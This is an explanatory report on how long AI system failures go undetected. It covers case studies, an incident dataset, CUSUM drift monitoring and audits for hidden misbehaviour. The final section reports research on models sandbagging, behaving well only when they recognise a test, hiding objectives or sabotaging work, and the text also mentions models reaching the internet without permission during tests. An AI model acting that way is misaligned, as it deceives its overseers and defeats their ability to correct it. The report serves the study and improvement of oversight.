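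The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the cause. The training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The metaphors had also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI retired it in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement, but by then the company had started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the same habit.

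The goblins did little harm. The change was detected quickly, but it took a long time for anyone to treat it as a fault. A limit on detection time alone would have been met in November.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released new software on 20 August 2025. It changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way, and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's chronology appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US car-safety regulator:

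| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | First release of the faulty software | 0 |
| Mid-September | Wide deployment | about 26 |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's own monitoring picked up | 33 |
| October | Engineers identify the cause | 42 to 72 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 vehicles | 77 to 89 |

Some of the 33 days before the first known event may not count as latency, because the fault was dormant until a car met a school bus in circumstances that triggered it. But earlier events could have gone unnoticed, so the first failure occurred sometime between 20 August and 22 September.

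On 22 September Waymo had a record of one car passing one bus. Engineers connected it to the new software only later, when they looked into a rise in such events. A company can therefore know about an event before it knows about the failure behind it. No car hit anyone, but police issued 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November, after the repair had begun.

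The school district in Austin, Texas, was also counting incidents. It had documented 19 by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's total had reached 24 by January. One of these incidents happened on 12 January, almost two months after the 17 November update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry covering that incident and the earlier ones. Either the update hadn't fully fixed the original problem, or the January incident had a different cause and was part of a second failure with its own onset and latency.

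### Eleven months without a filter

The longest delay among these cases was at Anthropic, which uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

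This was a latent fault, harmless unless somebody tried to misuse the model. Contractors' work went on as usual, so they had nothing to complain about. The blog post *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the fault to a setting for internal tests. Switching off the blocking also switched off the logs that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with another model, checked 62 flagged ones by hand, and found no case in which the model had given an attacker usable help.

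An operator could have found the gap quickly by regularly sending a harmless message that the filter should flag, just as a car tests its steering relay every time it starts.

In these cases, the delay depended more on what users could see than on how much harm the failure could do. Flattery that millions of people could notice lasted days, while a weapons filter was missing for most of a year when hardly anyone could tell. A score based on severity and occurrence would not have predicted that difference, which is a reason to record latency separately. But these few cases, which companies chose or had to disclose, can't establish how long a typical failure lasts.

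### A dataset of 36 incidents

Bajaj tries to answer that question with a larger collection of cases. Bajaj uses "evaluation blindness" to mean failures that no measurement in use can reveal. In one example, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer's review didn't catch them because the citations looked just like real ones.

The collection has 50 incidents, 36 of which come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files, company postmortems and news reports. The other 14 are composites based on anonymised experience at companies, and Bajaj excludes them from the claims about frequency. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

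| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves fail | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| All public incidents | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

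It makes sense that overloaded servers are noticed sooner than broken evaluations, because an overloaded server returns errors that set off alarms, while a broken evaluation is itself the check that should have raised one. The detection times are much less reliable than their order.

Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second engineer labelled the type of failure for 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but nobody independently checked the detection times or which incidents were silent. The times also look like estimates. Of the twelve in Bajaj's printed sample, the ten longest are all whole numbers of days, such as 7, 14, 30, 60 and 120.

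Some labels also don't match the paper's own scale. The sample includes a "delayed" failure that lasted three weeks, though the scale defines "delayed" as hours or days, and a "silent" one that lasted only a week.

This scheme defines evaluation failures as silent, so their 100% silent rate isn't a finding. Without them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent. The 30-day median for evaluation failures rests on only five incidents. The two of these in the printed sample are a model that did better on a benchmark but worse in real use, and a study whose test questions had leaked into the training data. Neither has an obvious date on which a deployed system started to fail.

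The paper also counts the Post Office Horizon scandal as an AI failure, though Horizon was an accounting system that didn't use AI. The British system, in use from 1999, reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices, and the failure went unrecognised for years. Removing one such case would barely change a median, but it could change an average a great deal.

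The median detection time is 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for evaluation failures, a factor of 360. Bajaj claims a difference of six orders of magnitude, but it is between two and three.

In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues examined a company's internal records of 156 serious incidents on a large platform for running language models. Automatic monitoring caught 74% of them, so at most 26% could have been silent, about half of Bajaj's share. The two results are compatible because the platform's incidents were failures in running models, which tend to set off alarms, and none of Bajaj's infrastructure incidents was silent. Court files, by contrast, start with someone who has already suffered harm. Neither source is a random sample of failures, so neither percentage applies to AI systems in general.

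### The delays that records leave out

A failure has a recorded latency only if somebody discovers it. The failures that last longest are the least likely to be recorded, so average latencies based on discovered failures are usually too low.

Suppose a researcher collects every failure that both began and came to light during a period of *W* days, and that failures begin at a steady rate. A failure that takes *L* days to discover is in the collection only if it began at least *L* days before the end:

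*chance that the record includes the failure = (W − L) ÷ W, or zero if L is longer than W*

A 90-day record would include 89% of the failures that take 10 days to discover, a third of those that take 60 days and none of those that take 200. If the three kinds were equally common, the true average latency would be 90 days. The records would give these results:

| Length of record | Failures included | Average latency in the record |
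|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 41% | 24 days |
| 1 year | 75% | 66 days |
| 10 years | 98% | 88 days |

The researcher could instead list every failure discovered during the 90 days, regardless of when it began. The list would then include some failures that went unnoticed for 200 days, but only in systems that had been running at least that long. Many AI deployments change models every few months, and after an operator retires a model, it may never discover the failures it had missed.

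Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They can record that each of those patients survived at least a certain number of months. An AI operator can't record a minimum duration for an undiscovered failure because it doesn't know the failure exists.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026 in which models had reached the open internet without permission during security tests. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. A record of incidents that closed at the end of July would have left out this one, which went unnoticed for at least six months.

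Very short delays are missing from public records too, because a company has little reason to write about a problem that an engineer fixes five minutes after an alarm goes off. The published median could therefore be too high or too low, even though the longest delays are certainly under-represented. MIT's tracker of AI incidents, which draws on voluntary reports, carries a warning about sampling bias for this sort of reason, and Bajaj acknowledges that public records favour severe cases.

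Researchers can reduce the bias by selecting failures by when they began and waiting, perhaps for a year or more, before calculating an average. Operators can also search old records whenever they build a new detector. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI did this with a tool for finding training runs in which automated graders had seen a model's private reasoning, and discovered that the mistake had affected recent models. Such a search works only if the operator has kept the records, and it finds only the kinds of failure that the detector can identify.

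## Measuring the time to detect slow drift

Past records leave out the longest delays, but an operator can calculate in advance how long a monitor would take to detect a failure of a given size. This is most useful for drift, a gradual or unannounced change in a system's behaviour or inputs, because a small loss of quality is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The mathematics comes from quickest change detection, which grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

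### A small drop in a noisy record

Suppose a company grades 200 of its chatbot's answers a day as pass or fail, and 80% normally pass. After an unannounced update, only 77% pass. (A wider set of evaluations eventually showed a drop of about this size in Claude Code.) The average falls from 160 passes a day to 154. But chance alone produces 154 passes or fewer on about one normal day in six, so a single day with 154 passes is weak evidence that the chatbot has become worse.

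The simplest monitor, a Shewhart chart, uses only the current day's result. If the company raises an alarm only on days with 141 passes or fewer, it will have a false alarm about once every three years. After the update, though, it will wait about seven weeks on average for an alarm. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* explains, the chart loses information because it leaves out earlier results.

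### The CUSUM procedure

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the weak evidence from every answer. For each result, the company divides its probability at the new pass rate by its probability at the old one and takes the natural logarithm. A pass is slightly less likely after the drop, so it scores ln(0.77 ÷ 0.80), or −0.038. A fail is more likely, so it scores ln(0.23 ÷ 0.20), or +0.140. The procedure is then:

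1. Start a running score at zero.
2. Grade the next answer. Subtract 0.038 for a pass or add 0.140 for a fail.
3. If the score is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the score has reached a chosen threshold, raise the alarm. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

When 80% of answers pass, the score falls by an average of 0.0026 per answer, so it stays near zero. When only 77% pass, it rises by an average of 0.0027 per answer and eventually reaches the threshold.

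The reset keeps earlier good results from hiding later bad ones. Without it, a year of normal answers would lower the score to about −190, and the score would take almost another year to return to zero after the answers got worse.

A CUSUM with about one false alarm every three years would detect this drop in about ten days, compared with seven weeks for the Shewhart chart.

### False alarms and Lorden's bound

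A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the average of a noisy series shifts after 500 observations, by too little to see on a graph. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length to false alarm, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Page judged the CUSUM by this measure and by the average time to detect a change present from the start. If the chatbot company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 graded answers, it will have one about every 50 days.

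Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms. The result covers the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment and after the most misleading data:

*best worst-case delay ≈ ln(average run length to false alarm) ÷ divergence*

The divergence measures how much evidence each observation provides, on average, that the change has happened. For a fall from 80% to 77%, it is 0.77 × ln(0.77 ÷ 0.80) + 0.23 × ln(0.23 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.0027, which is also the average rise in the CUSUM score per answer. The company needs ln(10,000), or about 9.2, units of evidence. Dividing 9.2 by 0.0027 gives about 3,400 graded answers, or 17 days at 200 a day.

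Statisticians call this a first-order delay, because the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees at least 10,000 answers between false alarms, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* notes, but for small changes this is far more cautious than necessary. If *h* is the threshold, two standard approximations show by how much:

*average run length to false alarm ≈ (e<sup>h</sup> − h − 1) ÷ divergence*

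*average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e<sup>−h</sup>) ÷ divergence*

At a threshold of 9.2, the company would have a false alarm only about once every 3.7 million answers, or 50 years. To get one false alarm per 10,000 answers, it could lower the threshold to about 3.4, which would cut the delay to about 900 answers. In practice, engineers find the threshold by simulation.

| Pass rate falls from 80% to | Divergence | First-order delay | Delay with a tuned threshold |
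|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.0105 | 880 answers (4 days) | 350 answers (2 days) |
| 77% | 0.0027 | 3,400 answers (17 days) | 900 answers (4.5 days) |
| 78.5% | 0.0007 | 13,300 answers (67 days) | 2,000 answers (10 days) |

Halving the drop from 3 points to 1.5 roughly quadruples the first-order delay, because the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the drop. With a tuned threshold, the delay only a little more than doubles, because the threshold can be lower for the smaller drop. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about four days to the delay for a 3-point drop.

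An operator can therefore calculate the detection latency for drift, but only after specifying the size of the drop, the number of grades per day and the false alarm rate. The calculations below use the first-order formula, which is simple and conservative.

### Grades that arrive late or never

The delay is 17 days if the company knows at once whether each answer was right. If the correct answers take a month to arrive, the delay rises to about 47 days. If they arrive promptly but for only 20 of each day's answers, it rises to 170 days. In the benefits case, the correct answers come mainly from appeals, and the people who appeal may not be typical.

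Operators can partly make up for a shortage of correct labels by having a second AI model grade the answers. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortens detection time. They had a small language model answer exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 labelled only by an AI judge. The monitor used the correct labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it.

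At step 200, the researchers switched to questions that a larger model had got wrong. The deployed model's average error rate since the start passed the tolerated limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the correct labels raised the alarm at about step 530, about 330 steps after the switch. With the AI judge added, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 500.

The gain depended on the judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 461. With the weakest judge, it came at step 528, no better than with correct labels alone. A version that adjusted how heavily it relied on the weakest judge raised the alarm at step 509. In a separate test on images, a monitor without any correct labels never raised the alarm, even though the error rate passed the limit.

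These delays are for a severe and sudden change, so slow drift would probably take longer to find. The method also becomes slower after a long healthy period because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the harder questions had arrived after 2,000 steps instead of 200, the average would have taken about 800 steps to pass the limit instead of 80. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its score can't fall below zero.

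### Graders that make mistakes or change

Even a steady grader slows detection if it makes mistakes. Suppose the company's grader marks 10% of good answers as fails and 10% of bad answers as passes. When the true pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, the recorded rate falls from 74% to 71.6%. This cuts the divergence almost in half and raises the delay from 17 days to 31.

A grader that changes is worse. If the provider of an AI judge updates it and it becomes more lenient just as the chatbot gets worse, the recorded pass rate could stay at 80%. The divergence would then be zero, so no threshold would detect the decline. If the judge becomes stricter while the chatbot stays the same, the company gets a false alarm. The company can distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the chatbot by having the judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of old answers, since any change in those marks must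 come from the judge. This check wouldn't reveal a grader that has always rewarded the wrong thing, as users' thumbs-up ratings may have done with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much a weak automatic score can slow detection within a single answer. Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 language model answers in which human annotators had marked where any invented passages began. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. The detectors processed each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using 33 measurements, such as the probability the model had assigned to each token.

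These measurements differed so much between true and invented text that the first-order delay was only 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The fastest detector took an average of 11.5 tokens in the 24% of cases it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as lasting until the end of the answer, the detectors' average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. The 11.5-token average excludes missed cases, so it has the same flaw as an incident record that includes only discovered failures.

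The permitted false alarm rate was also high, at roughly one false alarm for a user per typical answer of about 120 tokens.

Itkin traces most of the gap to the step that reduces 33 measurements to one score. That score kept only 0.78 of an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Rescaling it didn't help, and neither did adding a measurement that carried new information, because the trained score didn't use it. An operator who used the first-order formula with the divergence of the raw data, rather than of the score the monitor follows, would therefore expect detection to be much faster than it is.

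### Gradual change and linked answers

A CUSUM works best when quality drops all at once. Suppose the chatbot's pass rate instead falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, reaching 77% after 30 days. A CUSUM set up to detect a fall to 77% starts to climb steadily only after about 15 days, when the pass rate drops below about 78.5%. It raises the alarm around day 39, compared with day 17 for a sudden drop.

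If the company also reset its baseline every week, it might never notice the drift, because each week's results would be only 0.7 points worse than the last. It should compare new results with a fixed baseline instead.

Gradual change also makes it hard to say when the failure began. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model's decisions must become before the service counts as failed. With such a limit, two assessors could at least agree on when the detection latency began.

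Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should treat a deployed model's answers as a linked series, because earlier answers shape the prompts that follow. Suppose the company's 200 daily grades come from 20 conversations of ten answers each. In the extreme case where all ten answers in a conversation pass or fail together, the company has only 20 independent results a day, and detection takes 170 days instead of 17. If the company ignores the links and keeps the same threshold, it will also have more false alarms than it planned for.

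A monitor tuned on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports what happened when researchers developed detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, in long conversations with or without a planned drift:

| Model | Drifting conversations caught by a CUSUM within 33 turns | Drifting conversations caught by a simpler threshold rule | False alarms from the simpler rule |
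|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

On Llama, the simpler rule was almost as likely to raise an alarm without drift as with it. The samples are small, but they suggest that an operator should retest its monitor whenever it changes models. Until it does, the monitor may be least reliable just after an update, when a new failure is especially likely.

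### Choosing what to measure

A monitor can follow the wrong number perfectly. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, simulated a recommendation system whose output became repetitive while its accuracy barely changed. Each of the five weekly samples contained 100 outputs:

| Week | Categories in the output | Accuracy | Diversity (categories ÷ outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 |
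| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 |

Diversity fell by a factor of 6.7 (the paper rounds this to 6.5). With only 100 outputs a week, the small dip in accuracy was well within normal variation.

Bajaj cites Pandey's simulation as empirical evidence of evaluation blindness, but Pandey fixed the accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88 in advance, so the simulation illustrates a blind spot but doesn't show how often one occurs. The two papers also aren't fully independent, since Pandey was the engineer who checked Bajaj's incident labels.

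Pandey also describes a real recommendation system with the same problem. Its accuracy measures looked good, and the team discovered the repetition only after one to two weeks, when it deliberately checked diversity. Another system learned to attract clicks at the expense of users' long-term interests, and detection took several weeks. Pandey gives no underlying data for either case.

Another of Pandey's simulations shows how much the choice of metric can affect detection delay. A tool that supplied data to an AI agent began returning incomplete records without reporting an error. In the first stage of the failure, the share of incomplete responses rose from 4% to 22%, while the accuracy of the agent's decisions fell from 87% to 86%. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the first-order delay is about 43 tool responses for a monitor that counts incomplete records and about 21,000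 graded decisions for one that tracks accuracy.

An operator can't solve this by monitoring every measure. If the chatbot company tracked 50 unrelated measures, each with one false alarm per 10,000 answers, it would have a false alarm about once a day. To get back to one every 50 days, it would have to make each monitor 50 times less prone to false alarms, which would raise the delay in detecting the 3-point drop from 17 days to 24.

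Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, propose a monitor that learns what to look for. Before each new text arrives, the software uses the earlier ones to guess how the texts have changed, for instance that they have become shorter, and bets part of an imaginary sum of money on that guess. It compares the result with a set of texts from before monitoring began, so that on average the bets make no profit if nothing has changed. The operator raises the alarm when the winnings pass a limit, chosen according to how many false alarms it will accept. The guarantee on false alarms is only approximate, but 30 normal texts were enough for it to hold in the researchers' tests.

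Zhou and colleagues measured detection delay at the University of California, San Francisco, for monitors of software that drafts doctors' notes. They knew when the rheumatology department's software had received a new model, so they could count the delay from that point. Using notes and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after the update, they compared monitors with the same false alarm rate. Monitors that learned as they went detected the update much faster than those that tracked a fixed measure.

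But the update was an improvement. The new drafts were shorter and better organised, and many of the rheumatologists welcomed them. The monitors had correctly detected a change, but only people could judge whether it was a failure.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) has the same limit. It lets a customer test cheaply whether a provider has altered a hosted model, but not whether the model has become worse. It can still shorten the delay, because a customer who learns that the model has changed can grade extra answers the next day.

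### Harm to a small group

An average can hide a serious failure that affects few people. In one case Pandey describes, a system that looked up clients sometimes confused two who had nearly identical details. Every later step worked correctly on the wrong person's records and passed its own checks. Overall accuracy didn't change, and the team took several days to notice odd spikes in the final decisions.

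Suppose the chatbot's pass rate falls from 80% to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The overall pass rate falls to 77%, so a monitor that tracks it takes about 17 days to detect the change, as it would if the pass rate had fallen by three percentage points for every user. A separate CUSUM for the group, set up to detect a fall this large, needs only about 11 graded answers, which takes just over a day at ten answers a day.

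The company could run such a monitor for each of 20 equal groups without increasing its overall false alarm rate, as long as each answer belongs to only one group. Xie includes subgroup error rates among the measures operators could monitor.

Failures that affect very small groups are harder to detect. If the failure affected only one user in 1,000, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.06 points, and the first-order delay would be more than a century. The group's own monitor would receive one graded answer every five days and take about 55 days. The company could shorten this by grading more of that group's answers, but only if it had already thought to treat those users as a group. In the benefits case, the people affected shared a payroll company, and an agency that sorted its refusals by age or region could easily have missed them.

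## Measuring the time to detect sandbagging and other hidden misbehaviour

CUSUM and other drift monitors compare a system's recent results with those from a healthy period. When misbehaviour is hidden, there may be no healthy period to use. If a model has deliberately done poor work on security tasks since its first day, its pass rate on those tasks never falls, so a drift monitor has no change to detect. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and badly otherwise, will also produce steady test results.

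Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is especially hard to measure. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that evaluators have to compare a model's score with what the model could have achieved, which they may not know. For example, a model that scores 40% may be doing its best, or it may be deliberately underperforming when it could have scored 70%.

*Propensities Please* avoids this problem by testing whether a model is willing to sandbag. The model is given harmless data-analysis questions and told that some of its abilities will be removed if it answers too many correctly. If it then fails on purpose, this shows that it is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on any real test.

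Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Of five models that had not been trained to sandbag, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six, and the other three models did so on none.

### How long periodic audits take

Without a change to watch for, the operator has to go looking for the problem. Suppose it audits a model every *T* days, and each audit has a chance *q* of finding the problem, whatever happened in earlier audits. If the problem begins at a random time between two audits, the next audit is *T*/2 days away on average. The operator needs 1/*q* audits on average, so after the first one it waits for another 1/*q* − 1 intervals:

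*mean latency = T/2 + T × (1/q − 1) = T × (1/q − 1/2)*

| Days between audits | Chance that each audit finds the problem | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 135 days |
| 15 | 0.2 | 67.5 days |
| 30 | 0.4 | 60 days |
| 30 | 0.8 | 22.5 days |

If every audit succeeded, the mean detection delay would be half the interval between audits, as it is for a periodically tested emergency valve in a chemical plant. Doubling an audit's chance of success shortens the mean delay slightly more than auditing twice as often. Some delays are much longer than the mean. With a 20% chance of detection per audit, about 7% of problems would still be undiscovered after twelve monthly audits.

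### Problems that repetition never finds

The formula's weakest assumption is that an audit that missed a problem last month is as likely as any other to find it this month.

Suppose an operator knows that its audits find 20% of hidden problems. Each audit might have a one-in-five chance of finding any given problem, or the audits might always find one kind of problem and never find four other kinds that are equally common. After twelve audits, the operator would have found 93% of the problems in the first case but still only 20% in the second.

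In the second case, the operator could truthfully report that it discovers problems after 15 days on average, because the 80% it never discovers would not enter the calculation. It should therefore report both the share of problems that its method can't find and the mean latency for the rest.

Different audits can all miss the same misbehaviour if the model recognises them as tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The share in which it recognised the test may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

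Suppose a model behaves well in every audit it recognises. If it recognises half of them, an audit that would otherwise detect the misbehaviour 80% of the time detects it only 40% of the time, and the mean latency with monthly audits rises from 22.5 days to 60. If it recognises all of them, running more audits won't reduce the latency.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. But in one episode that involved pouring a liquid, it reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, and then poured the liquid anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites conflicting experiments. In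 one, adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. In another, with openly available reasoning models, such changes had little or no effect on the models' answers.

A difference like DeepSeek's would barely affect how long it takes to detect a common problem. In ten independent episodes, auditors would see at least one unsafe action 99% of the time at the higher rate and 94% of the time at the lower one. Recognition matters more when the misbehaviour is rare or when the model suppresses it completely.

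Some evaluators now measure separately whether models can recognise tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models' willingness to sabotage safety research and their ability to tell tests from real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which most outside auditors lack.

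### Estimating an audit's chance of success

An operator can't calculate *q* from its audit records, because it doesn't know how many problems the audits missed. It can estimate *q* by planting failures, much as the benefits agency could test its caseworkers with rejections it knows are wrong. To do this, researchers train some models to misbehave, mix them with normal ones and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which.

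Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in this way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used three models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

Even a perfect result says little when there are so few trials. If an audit misses a share *m* of problems, its chance of catching all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

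*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The approximation works well for more than about 20 trials. For three trials, the exact limit is 63%, so Anthropic's audit could miss almost two thirds of such saboteurs and still have a 5% chance of catching all three. If the company ran this audit every month, the mean latency could be between 15 and 66 days. Showing that an audit misses at most 5% of problems would take about 60 planted cases without a miss, and showing that it misses at most 1% would take about 300. The cases would also have to differ, since catching the same saboteur 60 times would be little evidence that the audit could catch others.

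Planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises naturally. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model to have one specific behaviour leaves recognisable traces inside it. A problem that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Auditors in an exercise also know that someone may have planted a problem.

But some planted cases may be harder to find than those that arise on their own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it first. A model that began underperforming on its own might have to plan in writing that a monitor could read. Estimates of detection time from planted cases can therefore be too short or too long.

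### Teams searching for hidden behaviour

In a 2025 exercise led by Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that was trying to conceal an objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of the teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The result shows that skilled people can find a well-hidden objective, but because all the teams studied the same model, it doesn't show how often they would find others. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't search for it again.

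Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors a harder task that also tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify them. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

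| Model | Truth | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on cybersecurity puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model out of five in the first phase and two out of five in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (Their percentages may exaggerate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a successful detection.)

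In each phase they caught one of the two sandbaggers, a different one each time. They dropped a correct accusation against Oak, so it is hard to say when they detected it. They suspected Oak in the first phase, but they also suspected all three harmless models, so an operator would have had little reason to act on the warning.

Yew shows how much auditors depend on a baseline. It was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted comparison, modified to appear larger. They expected more from a larger model, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging.

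Training was the most useful method. The auditors trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests. The auditors ran out of time before they could try this on cybersecurity puzzles. In a later check, training raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a science test, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

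In the first phase, a detector that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but it also gave false alarms on other models, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to use it as evidence. If the detector had been better validated, the same readings might have shortened the delay.

An earlier trial with simpler models went better. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless models. The two games involved only ten models in total and one team of auditors, which Taylor and colleagues consider too few to estimate a detection rate.

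Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers on the tasks where they had held back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before measuring their abilities, which would give a more accurate score even if nobody knew whether the model had been sandbagging. However, the training has to cover the task being measured. When the researchers trained Oak on other tasks, its score on the cybersecurity puzzles hardly changed. The method also requires a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals may resist this training better than their planted sandbaggers did.

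### Why an average success rate can mislead

Automated auditors let researchers test many more planted cases. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with every set of tools.

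The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. If an operator ran one such audit a month and these rates applied equally to every problem, the mean latency would be about 70 days with the chat interface and 37 days with the additional tool.

But the rates varied widely with how the researchers had trained the models. The average across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Using only the chat interface, the investigator discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it discovered selective scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model.

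Suppose an operator's models were equally likely to have either of these two problems. With monthly audits, the operator would find the first in about 17 days and the second in about 465, for an average of 241 days. Calculating the mean latency from the average success rate of 50% would give only 45 days. This calculation always underestimates the mean latency when some problems are harder to find than others.

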